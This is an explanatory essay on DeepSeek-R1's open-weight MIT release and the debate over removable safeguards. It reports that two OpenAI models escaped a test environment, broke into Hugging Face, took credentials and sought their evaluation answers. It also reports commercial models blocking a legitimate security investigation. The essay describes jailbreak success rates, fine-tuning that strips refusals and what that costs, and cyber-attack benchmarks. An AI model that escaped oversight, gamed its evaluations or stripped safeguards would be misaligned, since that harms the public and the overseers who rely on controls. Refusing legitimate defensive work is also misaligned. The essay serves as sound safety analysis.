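# DeepSeek-R1's open-weight release under the MIT License and the debate over removable safeguards

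## What DeepSeek released and what the licence allows

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that DeepSeek, an AI company based in Hangzhou, China, released on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. On tests of mathematics and programming, it scored about as well as o1, OpenAI's reasoning model of the time. OpenAI kept o1 on its own servers, whereas DeepSeek published R1's weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. Anyone with enough hardware could therefore run R1 without DeepSeek's involvement. A model released this way is usually called an open-weight model.

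DeepSeek released R1's weights under the MIT License, a short software licence that lets people use, change and resell them. The release intensified an older debate about whether developers should publish model weights. Supporters say that open weights let outsiders study a model, correct it and build on it. Critics reply that anyone who can change a model can also train it to stop refusing to help with crimes or weapons.

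### The models and who can run them

DeepSeek released eight models. The two large ones, R1 and R1-Zero, have 671 billion parameters each. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero purely by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers and giving it no worked examples to imitate. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. R1, the finished product, had further rounds of training for readability, helpfulness and harmlessness. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report by Daya Guo, Dejian Yang and colleagues at the company, describes both models.

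DeepSeek made the six smaller models by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It used R1 to produce about 800,000 samples and trained existing open-weight models on them, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. The table gives each model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4o scored 9.3% on the same test.

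| Model | Starting model | Licence of the starting model | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base | DeepSeek Model License | 77.9% |
| R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | DeepSeek Model License | 79.8% |
| Distilled 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Apache 2.0 | 28.9% |
| Distilled 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Apache 2.0 | 55.5% |
| Distilled 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama 3.1 | 50.4% |
| Distilled 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | Apache 2.0 | 69.7% |
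| Distilled 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Apache 2.0 | 72.6% |
| Distilled 70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Llama 3.3 | 70.0% |

For most people, the small models mattered most. The programmer Willison (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 and exploring DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B*, put R1-Zero at over 650 GB, far beyond the memory of an ordinary computer. A compressed version of the 70B model, which stores each parameter less precisely, is a 34 GB download that a high-end personal computer can hold. A determined hobbyist could also afford to run the full R1. The blogger snowkylin (2025), in *a note on deepseek r1*, reported that a very heavily compressed copy ran at a usable speed on a single Apple desktop costing about $5,600, though compression that severe usually reduces quality somewhat.

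In its launch announcement, DeepSeek (2025) also said that customers of its paid interface could now use R1's answers to fine-tune and distil other models. (Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour.) A developer could therefore pass some of R1's ability to another model without downloading R1.

### The MIT License and the licence it replaced

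Programmers have used the 171-word MIT License for decades, and *The MIT License, Line by Line* (2016) calls it the most popular open-source software licence. The copy that accompanies R1, DeepSeek's *MIT License*, permits anyone who obtains the material to use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense and sell it, free of charge. The only condition is that copies and substantial portions keep the copyright notice and permission text. DeepSeek supplies the material "as is", without any warranty, and accepts no liability for damage from its use.

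The 171-word licence doesn't limit what the model can be used for. A hospital, an army and a competitor of DeepSeek all receive the same rights, and none has to register, report or publish its changes. They can also add their own terms. NVIDIA's *deepseek-ai / deepseek-r1*, the documentation for a trial service that runs the model on NVIDIA's machines, lists two sets of NVIDIA terms alongside the MIT License.

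Releasing R1 under the MIT License was a change of policy. Less than a month earlier, on 26 December 2024, DeepSeek (2024) had released V3, the general-purpose model that shares R1's base, under a licence that DeepSeek (2023) wrote for its first models. That licence also allowed free commercial use and modification, but it prohibited eleven kinds of use, including any military use, harm to minors, harmful disinformation, defamation, and fully automated decisions that damage a person's legal rights. It also banned "inappropriate content subject to applicable regulatory requirements", a phrase whose scope depends heavily on the regulator.

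The older licence required anyone who passed the model on, or merely offered it as an online service, to include the same bans in an enforceable agreement with the next user. Its definition of a derivative covered any model trained on DeepSeek's outputs in order to perform similarly, even if that model contained none of DeepSeek's weights. If R1 had been released under those terms, the bans would also have applied to every model distilled from it. The licence also reserved a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise" and sent all disputes to courts in Hangzhou under Chinese law. DeepSeek dropped all of these terms for R1, which it was free to do as the owner of V3.

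DeepSeek's model card places the whole R1 series under the MIT License but notes that the distilled models come from bases with their own licences. This makes little difference for the four Qwen derivatives, because Apache 2.0 is also permissive and sets no limits on use. Meta's Llama licences, which DeepSeek could not waive, are stricter. They bind users to an acceptable-use policy and must accompany derivatives. The Llama-based 70B model, the strongest of the distilled models on several tests, is therefore subject to more legal conditions than R1 itself. When DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, it offered a single distilled model, built on Qwen, and Willison wondered whether Llama's terms were part of the reason.

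### Open weights, closed data

DeepSeek called R1 "fully open-source". Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025), who assess such claims for the European Open Source AI Index, disagreed within the week and judged DeepSeek's models "at best" open weights. In ordinary software, open source means that others can read and rebuild the program from its source. The nearest equivalents for a language model are the training data and the code that processed them, and DeepSeek published neither in usable form. (Their post also describes the weights as under a custom licence, which was true of V3 but not of R1.)

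The gaps remained at the end of 2025. The European Open Source AI Index's entry, *DeepSeek R1*, describes the pretraining data only as 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in Chinese and English, and reports no training code in the repository. In its *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models could not establish even the name of the program that collects web pages for DeepSeek. DeepSeek did release some samples of its later training data and the questions it used for reinforcement learning.

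Without the training data, outsiders cannot check what R1 learned from or repeat its training, so the claim to transparency is only partly justified. The worry about removable safeguards is less affected, because people can change the model's behaviour by fine-tuning the weights on new examples, without the original data.

### One request, two routes

Measures against misuse can be trained into a model or run separately on the provider's servers. A trained refusal is a learned tendency to decline certain requests, and it is part of the weights that users download. For R1, DeepSeek labelled 106,000 prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, trained a scoring model on them, and used the scores as a reward in the last stage of training. A service-side filter is software on the provider's servers that checks the model's inputs and outputs, and it is not included with the downloaded weights.

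On DeepSeek's own site, a user who asks how to make an explosive and adds a jailbreak, a text meant to trick a model out of refusing, faces two barriers. The first is R1 itself, which may decline to answer. The second is a filter that *DeepSeek-R1* describes. Software compares the user's message with a list of risky keywords. If one matches, the system sends the question and R1's answer to DeepSeek-V3 with eleven safety standards, and V3 judges whether the answer breaks any of them. The service can then retract the answer. A message that matches no keyword skips this review. The standards cover weapons, drugs and hacking, but they also require compliance with "local policies" and forbid advice on getting around network restrictions, so the filter serves both to prevent misuse and to apply Chinese content rules.

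When someone runs a downloaded copy of R1, the model's trained refusal is the only safeguard against a harmful request. If R1 answers, nothing removes the answer, and DeepSeek has no record of the request.

To measure the filter's effect, DeepSeek put 1,120 risky questions in Chinese and English to R1 with and without it, and had GPT-4o grade the replies. R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of the questions without the filter and 8.5% with it. When the testers added jailbreaks, the rates were 85.9% without the filter and 4.3% with it. The filter also made the service less useful, raising the share of questions without jailbreaks that it rejected from 5.6% to 27.3%.

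The 85.9% figure covers questions about prejudice, privacy and professional ethics as well as crime, so it does not measure how often R1 helps with weapons, or whether that help would work. The missing filter does not fully explain the figure, since DeepSeek-V3 without a filter gave unsafe answers to 36.4% of the jailbroken questions, less than half R1's rate. R1's trained refusals were unusually easy to bypass, and they were the only refusals that came with the download.

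DeepSeek has acknowledged the problem. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published on 17 September 2025, Guo, Yang and colleagues wrote that "a public model is also vulnerable to further fine-tuning" that could compromise its built-in protections. They rated R1's own safety as moderate, comparable to GPT-4o's, and the safety of the filtered service as superior. "Moderate" is fair for the plain questions, on which GPT-4o gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time, but generous for the jailbroken ones, where GPT-4o's figure was 30.4%. The GPT-4o results, however, include whatever filters OpenAI runs. The longer version of the paper advises developers who build services on R1 to add a filter like DeepSeek's. That is sensible for a company with customers to protect, but the MIT License doesn't require it. The warning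 about fine-tuning also came late, almost eight months after the weights went online, and in January Blankvoort and Dingemanse had found no risk assessment in DeepSeek's model card.

### What a stricter licence would have changed

Arguments about R1 often run together two decisions that DeepSeek could have made separately: publishing the weights and choosing the MIT License. Publishing the weights was enough to make the safeguards removable, because anyone who has the weights can change them. Later experiments tested how easily this could be done. Publication also made the release impossible to undo. DeepSeek could delete its own page, but it cannot remove or repair the copies that other people have downloaded or uploaded again, at least one of them with DeepSeek's copyright notice in place. A Chinese standards body linked to the country's internet regulator warned in September 2025 that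 open-sourcing foundation models would "complicate repairs" and help criminals to train malicious ones, tech360.tv reported.

DeepSeek's other decision was to choose the MIT License, which removed legal limits but had no technical effect. Under the older licence, the weights would have been just as easy to alter and just as hard to recall. That licence expressly granted perpetual and irrevocable rights, and the power it reserved to restrict misuse remotely would have little effect on an offline computer.

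The difference is large for a law-abiding company. Under the older terms, a defence contractor could not have used R1, and a bank that wanted to automate loan refusals would have needed a lawyer's opinion first. A firm selling a modified version would have had to bind every customer to DeepSeek's list of banned uses and accept the jurisdiction of the Hangzhou courts. The clause on inappropriate content might also have created legal risk for projects such as R1 1776, the version that the American company Perplexity retrained to answer questions on subjects censored in China.

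A stricter licence would have affected criminals much less than companies that obey licence terms. Someone planning fraud or an attack is already breaking laws with heavier penalties than a breach of licence, and DeepSeek would have to learn of the misuse and identify the person before it could sue. A stricter licence could still hinder criminals indirectly, because a cloud provider or model-sharing site can take down a derivative when the owner complains of a breach. That makes the derivative harder to find, but doesn't affect anyone who already has a copy.

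Even the older licence would have offered less control than it seems to, because it restricted how people could use a model but not how they could modify it. It explicitly allowed fine-tuning. On a plain reading, someone who trained the refusals out of a model and passed it on with the list of banned uses attached would have complied.

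## The case for open release and the example of R1 1776

Supporters of open release say its main benefit is the freedom to change the model. An organisation can run the weights on its own machines, so its questions never reach the developer. It can also inspect the model's behaviour without a provider's filters, and retrain the model to change behaviour it dislikes. Researchers also value this access. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall cites Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at Cambridge, who says that some closed providers give special access to people who study defence against cyberattacks, but that academics who study offensive capabilities find it much harder to get.

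Downloaded weights also stay the same when the developer changes its model. The non-profit SpeechMap.ai put 50 questions on subjects sensitive in China to successive DeepSeek models. When asked in Chinese, the original R1 fully answered 30% of them and DeepSeek's May 2025 update answered 2%, according to the China Media Project (2025), a research group that follows Chinese media. DeepSeek moved its own services to the update, but anyone who had downloaded the original January weights could keep using them.

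Models from outside China also refuse political requests. Fortune (2026) reported a test of ten commercial models from six companies, five of them American. On average, the models refused 34% of requests for political criticism involving countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those involving freer countries. A customer who objects to a closed model's refusals can complain or switch providers, but can retrain the model only if the provider offers fine-tuning, and only on the provider's terms.

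### Political censorship in R1

*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) collected 10,030 English questions that R1 censored but none of three other models flagged as harmful. R1 answered 97.3% of them with a stock statement favourable to the Chinese government and declined to answer the rest. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it declared that the island is an inalienable part of China. Both kinds of reply lacked the written reasoning that normally comes before R1's answers.

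This censorship was in the weights, so it remained when people ran R1 privately. Not every Chinese developer had trained its models this way. When run locally on the same questions, Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13.

### How Perplexity retrained the model

In February 2025 Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, released R1 1776, a fine-tuned version of R1 named after the year of the Declaration of Independence. Perplexity's experts had listed about 300 topics that China censors, and the company built a multilingual classifier that found 40,000 user prompts about them. Perplexity discarded prompts that contained personal information, prepared factual answers with reasoning in R1's style, and fine-tuned R1 on the prompts and answers.

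*DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, and The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* both report these training figures. Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, omits them but describes the evaluation. Perplexity assembled more than 1,000 test examples in several languages, and human annotators and language models judged whether each reply evaded the question or sanitised the answer. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* reports that R1 censored its answers to about 85% of the sensitive questions, while R1 1776 and GPT-4o censored none.

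Perplexity also checked whether the retraining had damaged R1's other abilities, and reported on the model card that R1 1776 performed on a par with the original. The two models differed by a few tenths of a percentage point on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), DROP (reading comprehension with some arithmetic) and MATH-500 (competition mathematics). On AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, R1 1776 scored 79.8% and R1 80.96%, a gap of less than one problem.

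### What Perplexity's tests left out

The censorship test measured whether R1 1776 would answer, not whether its answers were true. Perplexity did not disclose where it got the answers it trained the model on, as The Decoder noted, so outsiders could not check them for errors or a new slant.

Naseh and colleagues confirmed that R1 1776 censored none of their 10,030 questions. For 600 of the questions, they compared its answers with ones they had extracted from the original R1 using a jailbreak. Two OpenAI models judged which answer was more accurate. GPT-4.1 chose the original R1's answer in 58% of cases, and o3 chose it in 62.5%. In one example, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of the manifesto Charter 08, and GPT-4.1 marked both statements as false. These comparisons do not measure how many errors the answers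 contain, and the judges could be wrong, but the result counts against Perplexity's description of R1 1776 as "unbiased, accurate, and factual".

The evidence on bias is weaker. GPT-4.1 also judged the original R1's answers closer to those of OpenAI's o3-mini-high in about 70% of cases, but that shows bias only if o3-mini-high is neutral. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found that the original R1's anti-American framing was most common in Simplified Chinese, about half as common in Traditional Chinese and almost absent in English, a difference that a test counting only refusals would not detect.

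In March 2025 the China Media Project (2025) tried Perplexity's free version of R1 1776 and found its English answers more nuanced than R1's, but its Chinese answers largely unchanged. The model still called Taiwan an inalienable part of China and praised the government's record in Xinjiang. One possible explanation is compression. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) examined a smaller, 70-billion-parameter R1 1776. A compressed copy refused ten groups of topics, and the full-precision copy refused none of them. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's paid service had been running the compressed copy, and Perplexity fixed the problem by 8 April. The retraining had apparently suppressed the old behaviour without erasing it, and compression, a routine way to save memory, brought it back.

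Perplexity's model card includes no test of how the model responds to harmful requests. The compressed copy that Rager and colleagues examined still refused requests about weapons and self-harm, so removing the political censorship had not removed every other refusal. Microsoft later measured the effect on the full-size model.

### Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1

Microsoft used the same freedom both to remove censorship and to add safeguards. Its derivative, MAI-DS-R1, became generally available on the company's developer platform on 17 April 2025 (GitHub, 2025). Microsoft trained it on about 350,000 multilingual examples on topics with reported biases and 110,000 safety examples from Tulu 3, a public training set. R1 generated the reasoning and answers for both sets.

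The table shows results from Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*. The company used 3,300 prompts in 11 languages to test for censorship and 320 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, to test the safeguards.

| Test | R1 | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on censored topics answered | 30.7% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Relevance of those answers (0 to 4) | 1.68 | 2.76 | 3.62 |
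| Harmful requests that succeeded | 44.1% | 48.1% | 20.9% |
| Chemical and biological requests that succeeded | 35.7% | 42.9% | 14.3% |
| Cybercrime requests that succeeded | 51.9% | 50.0% | 38.5% |
| School mathematics in Chinese | 88.0% | 79.6% | 90.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 73.3% | 73.3% |

Microsoft's results call for caution because the company evaluated its own product against a rival's and the relevance score is an internal measure. In that evaluation, MAI-DS-R1 cut the success rate of harmful requests by more than half while answering almost every political question. About half of the reduction came from requests to reproduce copyrighted text, which matter less for public safety than the other harmful requests. More than a third of the cybercrime requests still succeeded.

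R1 1776 complied with only 13 more of the 320 harmful requests than R1 did. Microsoft's software also failed to parse 20 of R1 1776's replies and four of R1's, so the difference is too small to conclude that Perplexity weakened the harm refusals. The drop in Chinese mathematics is larger, and Perplexity could not have detected it with its four published benchmarks, which were all in English.

An academic project, *RealSafe-R1* (2025), also trained R1's distilled models to refuse more reliably. In one of its showcase examples, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model answered "What are ways of executing a person?" with a list of historical and current methods. The retrained model refused, though a student writing about capital punishment might reasonably prefer the original answer.

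Open release lets people strengthen a model's safeguards, but it gives others no reason to choose the stronger version. MAI-DS-R1 had better safeguards but attracted few users. Hugging Face, the main public library of open-weight models, showed 57,030 monthly downloads for R1 1776 and 284 for Microsoft's *MAI DS R1*, though the two counts may cover different months. OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, shows no provider serving *MAI DS R1* since 12 December 2025.

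### Censorship and safety are both learned behaviour

R1 1776 is an attractive example because few people outside the Chinese government want a model that recites official slogans about Taiwan. Perplexity, an outside company, removed almost all of a behaviour that DeepSeek had deliberately trained into R1, with little loss to the model's other abilities. That also makes the example uncomfortable, because R1's refusals to help with weapons are trained behaviour too and might be removed in the same way.

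Naseh and colleagues distinguish two kinds of refusal by comparing models. They use "global censorship" for refusals that R1 shares with models such as o1, Gemini and Llama, for instance on making explosives, and "local censorship" for refusals that only R1 makes. The distinction is useful, but it reflects how widely developers agree, not how the model works. Nothing in the weights marks one kind of refusal as propaganda and another as protection, and the MIT License permits people to remove either.

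Developers can still change R1's censorship and its refusals of harmful requests independently. Microsoft reduced the censorship and strengthened the harm refusals in the same model, so a company that wants frank answers about Tiananmen does not have to accept more help for bomb-makers. But DeepSeek cannot decide which of the two other people will remove. Someone with the opposite aims to Microsoft's could remove the harm refusals and leave the censorship in place.

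Such retraining can release only so much, because removing a refusal mainly changes a model's willingness to answer. The jailbreak that Naseh and colleagues used got the original R1 to answer 97.86% of the censored questions in full, so R1 already knew much of what Perplexity wanted it to discuss. For weapons, the damage from removing refusals depends on what the model knows and what people could find elsewhere.

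### When closed models refused to help a defender

In July 2026 Hugging Face had a practical reason to want a model without a provider's filters. An autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems, taken credentials and reached some internal datasets. To reconstruct the attack, the security team needed a language model to read more than 17,000 recorded events, including real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the team first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days and did not send the attack data or the credentials outside the company.

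Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission." He argued that attackers ignore safeguards anyway and that defenders need the same capabilities. His business depends on open models, and the company was more restrained in its disclosure, where it described the episode as "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

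Five days after that disclosure, OpenAI announced that two of its own models, one of them unreleased, had carried out the intrusion. They had escaped from a test environment and were looking for the answers to their evaluation. Keeping the weights private had not prevented the attack. In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) concluded that a ban on Chinese models would have left an American company less able to defend itself, but accepted that such models could contain hidden backdoors.

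The case for open weights is narrower than Delangue suggested. The commercial models failed because their filters could not identify legitimate users. Providers could address that by vetting security teams in advance and giving them a less restricted service. A company under attack would still have to send sensitive data to an outsider, which running a model in-house avoids. But attackers can download GLM-5.2 as easily as Hugging Face did.

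### Concentrated control and the limits of restriction

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep similar capabilities from malicious people elsewhere. He also objected to a few companies controlling the most powerful systems. R1 1776 supports this objection, since Perplexity could change how the model answered questions about Chinese politics without DeepSeek's permission.

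His argument about availability works only for capabilities that are already public. It gives no developer a reason to be the first to publish a more dangerous one, and a mistaken release would be permanent. For that reason, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes tiers of release, with openness depending on demonstrated safety. Open weights also reduce concentration less than Stoica's argument suggests, because they spread the use of models more than their production. DeepSeek alone decided what the original R1 learned, and its May update shows how much the developer can tighten the next version.

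Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restrictions on distribution are misdirected. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the specialised chips that AI needs, so for many governments a downloaded model is one of the few ways to control their own AI. If other countries restrict such models and offer no alternative, Gomes expects demand to move to offshore providers and unsupervised channels. Safeguards would also remain removable, because fine-tuning can remove a closed model's refusals too when its provider sells fine-tuning as a service. Gomes would instead build controls into hardware, using chips that can verify what they are running, and have an international body oversee them, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency oversees nuclear technology.

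Closed models share the weakness, but their providers can respond to it. A company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the training examples, filter the altered model's answers, close the customer's account and withdraw the model. DeepSeek can do none of this for a copy of R1 on someone else's computer. Gomes accepts that open weights give a country independence but also let people remove the safeguards, and calls the benefit and the risk "inseparable". The proposed chips would help only as they replaced existing hardware, and R1's smaller versions already run on ordinary personal computers.

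## The case that removable safeguards make open release dangerous

Critics of publishing models like R1 argue that anyone can remove the refusals, that the dangerous knowledge and skills remain afterward, and that the developer can't recall the copies. They conclude that developers should base the decision to publish on what the model could do without refusals, because someone will eventually run it that way.

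Within days of the release, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On DeepSeek's r1*, "None of our known alignment techniques survive contact with open weights." He called removing them trivial and expected people to use the result for scams, cyberattacks and terrorism. He didn't think R1 itself was a disaster. He guessed that it probably raised the risk of one, but that society would most likely muddle through because R1 wasn't capable enough to do the worst things he had in mind. He saw no proven protection other than this limited capability, which protects less as models improve.

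### How easily the refusals come off

FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, tested the claim two weeks after R1 came out. For *Illusory Safety* (2025), Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues retrained the 70-billion-parameter distilled version of R1, not the full model, along with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then let customers fine-tune. They scored all four on StrongREJECT, a public test of whether a model refuses harmful requests and, if it answers, how specific and convincing its help is. Before retraining, the models refused almost every request, and none scored above 6% for harmfulness. Afterwards, they refused very few and all scored above 80%.

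A high score doesn't guarantee useful help. One altered version of the distilled model scored over 93% and refused only 1.7% of requests, but when the researchers read its answers, they found that it had stopped reasoning and that their quality had dropped badly. They therefore manually checked the version they reported, and its answers were typically detailed. Even so, StrongREJECT relies on a language model as its judge, and convincing instructions may not work.

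The three closed models failed as badly as DeepSeek's, which seems to weaken the case against open weights in particular. But Murphy and colleagues point out that a simple filter on the closed models' answers would have stopped the attacks tested. They doubt that filters would stop more sophisticated attacks, so the closed providers' advantage over DeepSeek is that they can keep responding to new attacks, not that their models are safe.

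Researchers at the University of Waterloo, FAR.AI and several other institutions later built TamperBench, a standard set of attacks for comparing how well models resist tampering, and presented it in 2026. They tried it on 21 popular open-weight models and could alter every one, according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. That is strong evidence that no leading developer has a safeguard that lasts, though it doesn't show how much damage each altered model could do. Sirisha Rambhatla, one of the researchers, called open models "essential to AI research and accountability", said the weaknesses might not be unique to them, and did not conclude that companies should stop publishing weights.

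People can also weaken refusals by accident. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which fine-tuning on harmless examples made models less safe. A company that adapts a model for its customers could therefore unintentionally publish a less safe version. But the effect can be small. In Microsoft's tests, R1 1776 complied with only slightly more harmful requests than R1 did.

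### Measuring the safety gap

Removing the refusals from a model that knows nothing dangerous does little harm. Dombrowski and colleagues, who also work at FAR.AI, therefore measure knowledge and willingness separately. For knowledge, they use nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. These questions are mostly harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them, but someone who can answer them probably knows related things that are not harmless. For willingness, they put 1,111 openly dangerous requests to the model and count how many it complies with. Multiplying the two rates gives a rough estimate of how much dangerous help a user could get. The safety gap is the change in that estimate when the safeguards come off:

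safety gap = (accuracy × compliance) after removal − (accuracy × compliance) before removal

A hypothetical model that answers 70% of the knowledge questions correctly and complies with 5% of the dangerous requests would score 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035. If someone removed its refusals and it then complied with 95% of the requests, its score would rise to 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665, although it had learned nothing new. The increase of 0.63 is the safety gap. A weaker model, with 40% accuracy and the same two compliance rates, would have a gap of only 0.36.

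Dombrowski and colleagues examined Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, in sizes from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Their main finding was that the gap widened as the models grew, partly because larger models generally know more, so their refusals block more information.

The numbers are only a proxy. Each question has four options, so a model that answered every question but could only guess would still score about 0.25. Passing a virology exam also doesn't show that a model could guide someone through making a weapon. A realistic test would need dangerous questions with expert answers, and publishing those would itself be hazardous. The gap also compares a model only with itself, so it doesn't show whether the same help was already available from a textbook or another model.

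### Can safeguards be made to last?

A developer could try to keep hazardous knowledge out of the weights, so that removing the refusals would expose nothing. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They built a two-stage filter for training data. Software first checks each document against a list of terms linked to biological threats, and more than 90% pass without further review. A small language model then reads the rest and decides which to discard. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the second stage and discarded every document the first had flagged, about 8% of the main training set.

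They then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filters. The filtered models did much worse on the targeted biology but as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text meant to teach them the missing material. Earlier tamper-resistant safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had failed within several hundred steps.

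This is the most encouraging result on durable safeguards, but it has serious limits. A filtered model can still use hazardous information supplied to it, for example through a search tool, and none of the defences in the study withstood attacks that combined more than one approach. The models were also small and, by design, not very capable. R1 has almost a hundred times as many parameters, and a model of that size might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology. Filtering has to happen before training, so it can't help with R1 or any other model that people have already downloaded.

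Filtering is also less promising for hacking than for biology, because so much of the skill is ordinary programming. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes all of the model's improvement over GLM-5.2 to training that came after the base model was complete, and reports that its cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". Z.ai must have expected some improvement, because Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company had the model practise finding vulnerabilities. Since the gains came from later training, filtering the base model's training data more strictly would probably not have prevented them.

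The February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, that nobody can recall open-weight models once they are released, and that people can use them where no one is monitoring. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* accepts that current tamper-resistant designs either weaken useful abilities or fail under attack, but argues that it is too early to dismiss them and calls for more investment.

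### What an open release adds

Even if people can remove every safeguard, a release is dangerous only to the extent that it lets them do harm they couldn't already do with other models and tools. Researchers call this added danger marginal risk, and the evidence on it differs between biology and hacking.

The best experiment on AI assistance in biology found no clear benefit for novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a set of tasks in a real laboratory with or without AI models. About 5% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant. So few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a modest benefit, and it didn't test trained biologists or the much stronger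 models of late 2026. Still, it is direct evidence that a model's score on biology questions can overstate what a beginner achieves with it in the laboratory.

The evidence on hacking is more worrying. In July 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, judged GLM-5.2 about as capable at cyber tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from that February (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). On 17 September CAISI called GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date". Twelve days later an Anthropic report, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders because it could build complete attacks on its own.

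Vonk (2026) collected the results of the two assessments in a blog post, *Open weights, no brakes*. The comparison models ran with their safeguards off.

| Test | Evaluator | GLM-5.3 | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, complete attacks on a browser component | Anthropic | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| Full takeover of open-source programs, 100 tasks | Anthropic | 4% | 6% (Claude Mythos Preview) |
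| ExploitBench, best of three attempts with partial credit | CAISI | 61.1% | 100% (best US score) |
| ExploitGym | CAISI | 9.4% | 44.4% (best US score) |

Anthropic's figures make GLM-5.3 look nearly equal to a model that the company had thought too dangerous to release. CAISI's figures put it well behind the best American results, by about four months overall. The difference comes partly from scoring and partly from Anthropic's use of its own model from five months earlier as the comparison. The security firm Irregular also got mixed results. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 completed three of the firm's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the firm's best result for an open model but still behind the leading closed ones.

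Anthropic also removed GLM-5.3's refusals. By Vonk's account, this cost about $4,400 in computing time, and the company estimated that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. The altered model refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, where the original had refused more than 90%, and it did no worse on science questions. Other people had put modified versions online within days of the release. Running GLM-5.3 takes data-centre hardware, so a criminal would have to rent machines, but removing the safeguards would add very little to the cost.

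Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings. It sells access to closed models, GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor, and Anthropic ends its report by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. That is a reason to prefer CAISI's capability numbers, although CAISI, as a US government body, isn't neutral about Chinese technology either. The result on removing safeguards is easier to accept because it is consistent with FAR.AI's work and TamperBench.

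Testing a stripped model on release day may also understate the risk, because published weights can be trained further. Mowshowitz had warned in January 2025 that if a few million dollars turned V3 into R1, publishing V3 was nearly the same as publishing R1. Z.ai went from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 in two months without changing the base model, and the score on Anthropic's takeover test rose from zero to 4%. To do the same with published weights, outsiders would need comparable skill and money, which most criminals lack but some governments have.

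### Weak safeguards and removed ones

Fasano and colleagues wrote that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards", and that simple techniques got past its refusals between 64% and 100% of the time. According to Vonk, the 64% came from a technique that used only user prompts, and the same technique failed on Claude. The 100% came from changing the weights, which no outsider can do to Claude.

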